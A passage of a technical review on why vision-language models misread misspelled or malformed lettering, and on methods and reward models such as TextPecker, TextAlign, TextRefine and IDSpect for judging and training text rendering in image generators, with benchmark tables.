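| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.5 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
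| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.1 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 35.6 |

Transcribing first also raised InternVL3.5-8B's F1 for detecting faulty pictures from 33.2 to 64.9. If half the pictures contain errors, that is still slightly below the F1 of 67 that a model would get by flagging every picture.

The summary helps a model work out the intended word, such as "tongs" where a bakery sign has "tongues". A judge of generated images already has the intended word and needs to read the letters in the image. A summary could make that reading less accurate, because the surroundings in Cheng and colleagues' misleading scenes made VLMs correct misspellings more often. A proofreader would also accept WILDLIFE EXPLORER where the prompt asked for WILDERNESS EXPLORER, and might reject a brand name with a deliberately odd spelling.

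### Mixing in an earlier layer

Liu, Shu and colleagues developed a method that requires no training and changes the model's calculations while it writes. The method first locates the text by measuring how much attention each image patch receives from the question in the last layer and keeping the top 128 patches. Some of these are background patches that the model uses to store general information about the image. To remove them, the method compares the attention among the 128 patches in the first and last layers and drops the patches whose attention hardly changes.

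The program then selects the layer that concentrates its attention most on the remaining patches, and mixes that layer's internal state into the final one:

new state = (1 − w) × final state + w × state of the selected layer

With w set to 0.1, the new state is 90% from the final layer and 10% from the selected layer, and the model uses this mixture to choose its next token. Giving the selected layer more weight does not help, and at w = 0.8, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's TextHalu-Bench score drops to 27.2.

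At w = 0.1, the score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 46.5 to 50.6 for Mini-Monkey, but only from 27.9 to 28.5 for LLaVA-NeXT. Liu, Shu and colleagues attribute the small gain to LLaVA-NeXT's weak text recognition. This makes sense, because mixing layers cannot recover the difference between COEFEE and COFFEE if no layer distinguishes them.

Since a randomly chosen layer worked almost as well, perhaps any earlier layer dilutes the final layer's preference for familiar words. Part of the improvement may also have come from the models finding more text. The method took about a third longer to run, and it requires access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial judges. The tests used photographs and diagrams, not generated images.

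### Training a model to leave gaps

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop guessing at illegible characters. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, consists of questions about receipts, identity cards and other documents with blurred or covered text. The model must copy clear characters, copy damaged but recognisable ones and mark them as damaged, and leave a blank for illegible ones. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and a completely hidden "t" and "i". The correct answer leaves gaps for the "t" and "i" and keeps the other seven letters, including the "e".

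The researchers first trained the model on worked examples and then used GRPO with this reward:

reward = c₁ × similarity on unclear characters + c₂ × similarity on clear characters + c₃ × similarity of the final answer

The c's are weights, and edit distance determines each similarity. The trained model averaged 58.05 out of 100, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o. With the worked examples alone, it averaged 52.20, so the reward added about 6 points. All three parts of the reward were useful. When the researchers rewarded only clear characters, the score on unclear ones fell from 61.34 to 44.15. Results on ordinary text-reading tests barely changed.

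The trained model probably beat GPT-4o partly because it had practised the task's unusual rules. Learning to leave gaps would still be useful for a judge, because it would no longer give full marks to a sign with an illegible letter. But the training covers hidden letters, not clear letters in the wrong place, so it may not help a judge catch misspellings like COEFEE. The tests also didn't include generated lettering. GPT-4o's image generator made some of the document templates, but the researchers added the text in Photoshop.

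Two other experiments trained models on legible but incorrect text. Liu, Shu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 10,000 photographs in which they had inserted, deleted or replaced letters, but its TextHalu-Bench score rose by only 0.8 points. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had more success training three VLMs on 3,000 true and false handwritten equations mixed with 3,000 other expressions. Repair rates fell by 3.0 to 6.1 percentage points, and accuracy on true equations rose by 3.9 to 7.4.

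After this training, none of the three models clearly made repairs at more than twice the chance rate. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama still do not count the remedy as a success, because they also required clear evidence that the ratio of repairs to chance had at least halved. The training had not covered wrong digits in the numbers being added, subtracted or multiplied, and the benefit extended to these errors in only one model.

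Training can also make literal reading worse. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the language abilities of a small VLM. The resulting model read PEAEC as "peace" and failed on 11 of 50 images of meaningless text, while the comparison model failed on 4.

### Removing the language prior

If the prior causes the error, a program could measure it and take it out of the score. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, did this for image captions with a method they first released in 2023. The VLM does not write anything. The program calculates how probable the model finds each candidate caption, with and without the image:

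corrected score = P(text | image) ÷ P(text)^α

An α of 0 leaves the prior in place, and an α of 1 removes it completely. The researchers estimated P(text) by giving the model one to three images of random noise.

The café sign's invented odds illustrate how this could affect spelling. The prior favours COFFEE by 10,000 to 1, while the picture favours COEFEE by 5,000 to 1. The table compares that sign with a correctly spelled one in an ornate font, where the picture misleadingly favours COEFEE by 2 to 1.

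| α | Clear COEFEE sign: odds of COEFEE to COFFEE | Ornate COFFEE sign: odds of COEFEE to COFFEE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 (wrong) | 1 to 5,000 (right) |
| 0.5 | 50 to 1 (right) | 1 to 50 (right) |
| 1 | 5,000 to 1 (right) | 2 to 1 (wrong) |

Removing the whole prior exposes the misspelling but makes the model reject a correct sign. Removing only part of it gives the right result for both signs in this example, although the best α would vary with the model and the images.

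Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with captions. On Winoground, where models must match similar captions to the right images, full correction raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 36.3 to 44.3. On another test, where the wrong captions were jumbled sentences, it lowered the accuracy of BLIP, an older VLM, from 99.5% to 44.5%. Dividing by prior probability inflates the scores of jumbled sentences because they, like misspelled words, are very improbable.

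There appears to be no published test of this formula on rendered lettering. The closest evidence is on contrastive decoding, which makes a similar adjustment at each token the model generates. It runs the model a second time with the image missing or degraded, and penalises tokens that remain probable. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two versions on scanned books. M3ID, which removes the image, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's median character error rate by 1.73 percentage points in Ancient Greek but raised it by 2.91 in Arabic. VCD, which adds noise to the image, had no clear effect in Greek and lowered the rate by 0.50 points in Arabic.

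*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), however, argues that contrastive decoding's apparent success in stopping VLMs from describing absent objects is spurious. It attributes the gains to a side effect of the method, which pushes the model towards always choosing its most probable token.

Removing the prior may be unnecessary for reinforcement learning. All the pictures in a GRPO group have the same requested text, so P(COFFEE) is the same for each, and dividing by it does not change their ranking. In Lin and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5's score for choosing the right image for a caption was 37.0 with or without the correction.

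A reward could therefore use the probability of COFFEE given each picture, instead of a transcript. In the invented example, that probability is about 0.67 for the COEFEE sign and almost 1 for a clear COFFEE sign, so the correct sign gets a higher reward even though the most probable transcript is COFFEE for both. But fonts, blur and size also affect the probability. With a strong enough prior, they could change it more than a single wrong letter does, so developers would first need to test the reward on pairs of generated signs that differ only in spelling.

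## Rewards that inspect characters and strokes

Developers can also train a model to spot malformed characters and use its output as the reward. Zhu and colleagues did this with TextPecker, a VLM that transcribes the text in an image and replaces each malformed character with a marker. Generators trained on its scores usually drew better text than those trained on an ordinary OCR reward, although the OCR reward alone produced most of the improvement in English text. Three later rewards, TextAlign, TextRefine and IDSpect, check for small defects in other ways.

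### How TextPecker learned to mark malformed characters

Zhu and colleagues collected pictures containing text from eight image generators. An OCR engine drafted a transcript of each one, then annotators corrected it and replaced malformed characters with a marker. If letters had run together so badly that nobody could count them, one marker stood for the whole word. This produced 131,100 labelled pictures and 559,600 labelled regions of text.

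Human labels could not cover all the ways thousands of Chinese characters can be miswritten, so the researchers also wrote a program that stores a character as a series of strokes and damages it. The program can delete strokes, swap the positions of two strokes, or insert strokes from another character. It then places damaged and normal characters, in fonts from a pool of 976, on varied backgrounds. The program produced 552,500 samples with damaged characters and 180,000 with normal text. With the human-labelled samples, the total was about 1.4 million.

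The researchers trained two general-purpose VLMs on this data. On their own test, Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 for marking flaws in whole pictures rose from 0.03 to 0.86 in English and from 0.02 to 0.93 in Chinese. InternVL3-8B reached 0.87 in English and 0.93 in Chinese. Training also made both models more accurate at reading the normal text in generated pictures.

Some of the Chinese result comes from synthetic test items made by the same program as the training data. The table lists results on these items separately for InternVL3-8B. The last column is the share of normal text that the model read correctly.

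| Training data | F1 for flaws, all Chinese pictures | F1 for flaws, generated pictures only | Text read correctly, generated pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.955 |
| Human labels | 0.727 | 0.866 | 0.849 |
| Human labels and synthetic samples | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.917 |

The synthetic samples raised F1 by 0.200 on the full test but by only 0.035 on generated pictures. Training on human labels had made the model worse at reading normal Chinese text. The synthetic samples reversed most of that decline, but the final model still read less of this text correctly than the untrained model. In English, the synthetic samples slightly lowered F1 on generated pictures, from 0.874 to 0.850.

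### A harder test from another group

TextPecker did much worse on the single Chinese characters labelled by Chen and colleagues, who also tested their own checker, TextVerifier.

| Reader | Malformed characters flagged (of 642) | Correct characters flagged (of 6,716) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextPecker, Qwen3-VL version | 491 (76%) | 531 (8%) | 0.590 |
| TextPecker, InternVL3 version | 322 (50%) | 525 (8%) | 0.433 |
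| TextVerifier | 551 (86%) | 113 (2%) | 0.844 |

The Qwen3-VL version caught far more errors than the untrained VLMs in the same test, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. The InternVL3 version had done slightly better on Zhu and colleagues' test, but here it did worse than PP-OCRv6's confidence values, which had an F1 of 0.444 with a fixed threshold.

Several differences could explain the drop. TextPecker was trained with a broader definition of a flaw than Chen and colleagues use. It was also trained on whole pictures and regions of text, so single characters may be unfamiliar input. Because only 9% of the characters in this test are malformed, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The same problem would arise in training with generators that rarely make mistakes.

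### The reward

TextPecker's reward combines the word-matching score, which pairs requested words with words in the transcript, with a score for well-formed characters:

structural quality = 1 − w × (malformed characters ÷ all characters in the transcript), limited to between 0 and 1

reward = 0.5 × word-matching score + 0.5 × structural quality

Zhu and colleagues set w to 5 in training, so that a rare flaw noticeably affects the reward, and to 1 when they evaluate finished generators. If 2 of 40 characters are malformed, the structural quality is 1 − 5 × 2/40, or 0.75, in training and 1 − 2/40, or 0.95, in evaluation. In training, the score reaches 0 when one character in five is malformed, and further flaws don't lower it.

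A malformed character also counts as a wrong letter in the word-matching score, so it lowers both halves of the reward. The following table gives the training reward for four signs that should read FRESH COFFEE, assuming the transcript is accurate and spaces don't count.

| Sign | Word-matching score | Structural quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH COFFEE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FRESH COEFEE | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
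| FRESH COFFEE with one malformed F | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| FRESH | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A malformed F lowers the reward over six times as much as a misspelling does, even though customers would probably mind the misspelling more. It also lowers the reward slightly more than leaving out COFFEE altogether. The same is true of longer texts if the average word has five letters. A generator could therefore get a higher reward by leaving out words it draws badly. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, since the generators' word-matching scores rose during training.

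### Training three generators

The main comparison uses GenTextEval, a set of 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts that Zhu and colleagues assembled mostly from existing benchmarks. They trained each generator once with an OCR reward and once with the TextPecker reward. They then used TextPecker to measure structural quality and word matching (the paper's "semantic score").

| Generator | Quality: untrained | Quality: OCR reward | Quality: TextPecker reward | Semantic: untrained | Semantic: OCR reward | Semantic: TextPecker reward |
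|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 [dev], English | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.719 |
| SD3.5-M, English | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.265 | 0.462 | 0.506 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.897 |

An imperfect OCR reward accounted for most of the structural gain in English. Its share was 96% for Flux.1 [dev] (0.304 of 0.316), 93% for SD3.5-M, and 89% for Qwen-Image.

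After training with the OCR reward, about 2.4% of Flux.1 [dev]'s characters were malformed by TextPecker's count, compared with 1.2% with the TextPecker reward. The TextPecker reward also raised the semantic score by 0.117 more than the OCR reward did. In Chinese, where a malformed character is more often mistaken for the correct one, the OCR reward achieved half the structural gain of the TextPecker reward.

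### What the new reader contributed

The TextPecker reward differs from the OCR reward in its reader, its way of matching words and its structural quality term. Zhu and colleagues introduced these changes one at a time for Flux.1 [dev].

| Reward | Structural quality | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 with string score | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| PP-OCRv5 with word matching | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| TextPecker with word matching | 0.984 | 0.702 |
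| TextPecker with word matching and structural quality | 0.988 | 0.719 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reader. Changing it raised the semantic score by 0.058, about half of the full reward's gain over the original OCR reward. It also produced two-thirds of the gain in structural quality, before the reward had a separate term for malformed characters.

The same change raised structural quality more on SD3.5-M, from 0.910 to 0.956, according to the supplement by Zhu and colleagues. This figure is less certain because the supplement gives the version trained on the original OCR reward a quality of 0.907, while the main comparison gives it 0.940. The scores for the untrained generator and the full TextPecker reward are the same in both places.

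The advantage also depends on how the generator is trained. In a later experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a more stable training method and added two measures of visual appeal to both rewards. TextPecker's semantic lead over OCR on GenTextEval shrank from 0.117 to 0.023 for Flux.1 [dev], but it grew from 0.010 to 0.068 for Qwen-Image in English.

### Independent measurements

TextPecker supplied both the reward and the measurement in these comparisons, so a generator could learn to draw shapes that TextPecker wrongly accepts and raise its score without improving the text. Other readers provide a better check of whether the text has improved.

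The benchmarks' own scores, which use different readers, support some of the gain. Flux.1 [dev] scored 0.845 on OneIG-Bench with the TextPecker reward and 0.754 with the OCR reward, but its CVTG-2K score barely changed. Qwen-Image's scores with the two rewards differed by less than 0.01 in either direction.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, repeated the comparison with their own training runs. These are their results for Flux.1 [dev]:

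| Test | Untrained | OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongText-Bench | 0.620 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| OneIG-Bench | 0.543 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.503 | 0.686 | 0.772 |
| GenTextEval, structural quality | 0.661 | 0.838 | 0.836 |
| GenTextEval, semantic score | 0.352 | 0.589 | 0.582 |

The OCR reward again gave most of the gain, and TextPecker was ahead on the three older benchmarks. But its large lead on GenTextEval disappeared, so the size of that lead in the original study was probably due partly to the training set-up. Training a newer version of Qwen-Image with the OCR reward made it slightly worse on English LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K, while training it with TextPecker made it slightly better.

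Chen and colleagues used TextVerifier to measure the share of Chinese characters that Qwen-Image drew correctly. The share was 81.2% before training, 82.2% after training on a string score alone and 91.9% after training on the TextPecker reward. This confirms, with a different reader, that TextPecker improves Chinese characters. The string score added only one percentage point, so OCR rewards that work in English may not work in Chinese, although Zhu and colleagues measured a larger gain with their own OCR reward.

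The only human comparison of the two rewards comes from Hu and colleagues. Ten people judged the accuracy of the text in pictures without knowing which version had made each one. They chose the version trained on the OCR reward 9.4% of the time, the untrained generator 21.3%, the TextPecker version 22.5% and Hu and colleagues' own version 46.8%. They chose the TextPecker version more than twice as often as the OCR version, but hardly more often than the untrained generator. Some people who chose Hu and colleagues' version might otherwise have chosen mainly the TextPecker version, so TextPecker might do better in a direct comparison with the untrained generator.

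Hu and colleagues' own method also marks malformed characters, but it scores each piece of text separately and applies that score to the corresponding part of the image. One bad word on a poster therefore does not lower the scores of the good ones. Separate scoring and crediting improved results more than the penalty for malformed characters did. With the same reader, adding the penalty raised the newer Qwen-Image's semantic score on English GenTextEval only from 0.798 to 0.803, while scoring and crediting each piece separately raised it to 0.844.

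### TextAlign's eight questions

TextAlign (Cui et al., May 2026) uses a general-purpose VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of a specially trained reader. The model receives the image and the requested text, then answers the eight yes-or-no questions in three separate calls. For the questions about words, it is told to extract the text from the image, ignore capitalization and punctuation, and compare the result with the requested text word by word. If even one of the three replies cannot be parsed, the program discards the image.

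Cui and colleagues used the reward with GRPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse pictures. GRPO gave the larger improvements. On their own benchmark, with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 reading the results, GRPO had these effects:

| Generator | String score: before | String score: after | All words correct: before | All words correct: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
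| SD3.5 | 0.588 | 0.603 | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| Flux.1 [dev] | 0.577 | 0.608 | 16.7% | 20.4% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.874 | 0.889 | 52.8% | 56.5% |

These gains are much smaller than TextPecker's, although the tests and training runs differ too much for a direct comparison. One possible reason is that the questions check whether a type of error is present, not how often it occurs. A menu with one wrong letter scores 7/8, and so does a menu with one wrong letter in each of twenty words, so the reward doesn't favor the first. A weak generator that makes every type of error on a long text would get almost the same reward for each attempt.

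TextAlign probably inherits its VLM's tendency to autocorrect misspelled text. Asking about individual characters does not stop the VLM from reading COEFEE as COFFEE, and having COFFEE in the input may make that more likely. The question about badly misshapen characters has a similar weakness, since the VLMs in Chen and colleagues' test missed many malformed characters. But TextAlign asks only about severe distortion, which should be easier to notice.

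The character questions still seem to provide useful information. When Cui and colleagues removed them, Flux.1 [dev]'s string score fell from 0.608 to 0.572, slightly below its score before training. If Qwen3.5-9B had corrected every misspelling, it would always have given the same answers to these questions, and removing them should have made little difference.

The measurements can't show how many errors the reward missed, because PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is also a VLM and may read the same misspelled words as correct. On LongText-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B read the pictures, so a misspelling that it missed in training would also count as correct in the test. The human votes for TextAlign's pictures are stronger evidence that the text improved, but they don't measure how often the reward was wrong.

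### TextRefine's graded reading of a character

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published TextRefine, which adds text to product posters or replaces a character in them. It uses different rewards for the two jobs.

For added text, the program averages the similarity between each requested phrase and its closest match in the OCR output. It multiplies this average by a coverage factor that falls with every missing or unrequested phrase. If a poster has the three requested phrases and one extra, the factor is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Text that covers too much of the product or the existing lettering counts as missing. If the resulting score exceeds 0.5, the program adds a bonus for leaving the rest of the poster unchanged. On 629 test posters, training with these rewards raised the share of requested phrases that matched from 87.1% to 91.9% and cut the number of extra phrases from 52 to 18.

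For a replaced character, the reward is the highest probability that PP-OCRv5 assigns to the requested character at any position in the cropped image. An ordinary OCR reward is 1 if the engine outputs the right character and 0 otherwise, whereas TextRefine's reward falls if a missing stroke lowers the probability. It also gives a failed attempt with a probability of 0.30 a higher reward than one with 0.05, so the generator can learn from a character that is getting closer to the right shape.

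Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 rare Chinese characters. Accuracy was 69.5% before reward training, 73.0% with the all-or-nothing reward and 76.0% with the graded one. The difference between the two rewards is six characters, and the paper's main results give the graded version only 74.5%, so its advantage is uncertain. Accuracy was also measured with PP-OCRv5, which counts any character it can recognise as correct. The test therefore shows that the characters became easier to recognise, but not that their strokes were right.

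The choice of training examples may leave some errors uncorrected. Wang and colleagues had the generator attempt each candidate example five times and kept the examples whose rewards varied most, which avoids wasting time on groups with equal rewards. But if the OCR engine reads five malformed versions of a character as correct with high confidence, the rewards hardly vary and the example is unlikely to be chosen.

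### IDSpect's partial credit for components

Most Chinese characters consist of smaller components in a particular arrangement. 明 ("bright"), for example, has 日 on the left and 月 on the right. An Ideographic Description Sequence writes this as three symbols: one for the left-right arrangement and one for each component. Xie and colleagues built their September 2026 reward, IDSpect, on a reader that outputs these sequences instead of whole characters:

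component score = 2 × matching symbols ÷ (symbols in the requested text + symbols in the reading)

If the generator draws the wrong left side of 明, the reader may match the arrangement and 月 but not 日. The component score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.67. A reward that compares whole characters would give 0, the same as for a character with every part wrong. In Xie and colleagues' example of a malformed character, the component score was 0.22, while TextPecker marked the character as malformed and gave it 0. IDSpect's final reward is the average of the component score and a string score from an OCR engine.

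Xie and colleagues trained the reader on a million images of randomly combined characters, with rare characters about as frequent as common ones, so that it would not rely on a language prior. A reader trained on ordinary Chinese sentences could recognise a familiar character and output its standard components without checking them against the image.

The IDSpect paper compares its results for Qwen-Image with the published results for the other rewards. On Chinese GenTextEval, IDSpect reached a structural quality of 0.979 and a semantic score of 0.911, compared with 0.973 and 0.897 for TextPecker and 0.953 and 0.874 for OCR. TextPecker was also the evaluator, which makes IDSpect's lead over it more convincing. However, the IDSpect run used different training software and settings, which could account for differences this small. The comparison also used no human raters.

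The component reader can still miss a defect within a component. Like an OCR engine, it must choose from a fixed list, so it may read a 日 with a broken stroke as 日. Chen and colleagues argue that errors in generated characters are often broken or merged strokes that do not turn one component into another.

The four systems differ in what they inspect and in how far their results depend on their own reader:

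| | Reader | Does the reader receive the requested text? | Credit for a partly correct character | Source of the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextPecker | VLM trained on labelled flaws | No | None | TextPecker, with later checks by other groups |
| TextAlign | General-purpose VLM | Yes | None | Another VLM and human votes |
| TextRefine (replacement) | OCR engine's probabilities | No, the program looks up the requested character afterwards | Graded by probability | The same OCR engine |
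| IDSpect | Component reader and OCR engine | No | Graded by component | TextPecker |

### Failures on stylised fonts

TextPecker's training helped it less with unusual lettering. On normal text generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it read 83.3% of the proper text correctly, compared with 66.6% for the untrained InternVL3-8B. On extremely stylised text, that advantage disappeared, with TextPecker at 57.7% and the untrained model at 58.8%. Low contrast was much less of a problem, with TextPecker at 83.9% and the untrained model at 74.2%.

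More synthetic data would not easily fix this, because Zhu and colleagues' program needs stroke data for a font to damage its characters, and most artistic and proprietary fonts have none.

Hu and colleagues show examples in which TextPecker marked some small, faint but valid text as defective, and read a malformed character in artistic lettering as normal. The first error would discourage a generator from drawing such text, and the second would let real defects through. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common either error is.

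### The cost of labels

Labelling 690,700 samples by hand was the most demanding part of building TextPecker. Running it during training adds little time because it works alongside the generator. A hundred training steps for SD3.5-M took 5.52 hours with TextPecker and 5.40 hours with PP-OCRv5. Zhu and colleagues have released the model and dataset, so other groups don't need to repeat the labelling. New scripts would still need new labels, as the current data covers only Chinese and English.

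The other three rewards need no human labels for malformed characters. TextAlign uses an existing VLM, TextRefine uses an existing OCR engine, and IDSpect's reader learns from correctly drawn characters. *GlyphPrinter* replaces the numerical reward with preferences between better and worse regions of text, but people have to provide those preferences.

TextVerifier offers the best evidence that a model can learn to detect malformed characters without labelled flaws. It was first trained to match 12.7 million images of single characters, which existing software had located and identified, with their component sequences. To check a new character, it measures how far the image is from typical correct versions of the same character. At this stage its training had included no deliberately malformed examples, but it already scored an F1 of 0.802 on Chen and colleagues' test, well above TextPecker's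 0.590.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model to fill in missing text in pictures, saving copies during training. An early copy often got strokes wrong, while a late copy drew the same character in the same place mostly correctly. Training TextVerifier on about 700,000 such pairs, together with synthetic stroke errors, raised its F1 to 0.844. When it was used as a reward for Qwen-Image, 91.5% of characters were correct, compared with 91.9% for TextPecker, whose model is more than 20 times as large. These percentages also come from TextVerifier's own reader, and the method has been tested only on Chinese.

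People still have to label the test pictures. Giving each picture a single verdict takes little work but doesn't show which words are wrong. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) had annotators mark each word instead, as well as the gaps between words where extra text appeared. On pictures from 30 prompts, the annotators disagreed substantially less than when they gave one overall judgement. Marking individual characters takes even more work, but a test set needs far fewer labels than a training set.
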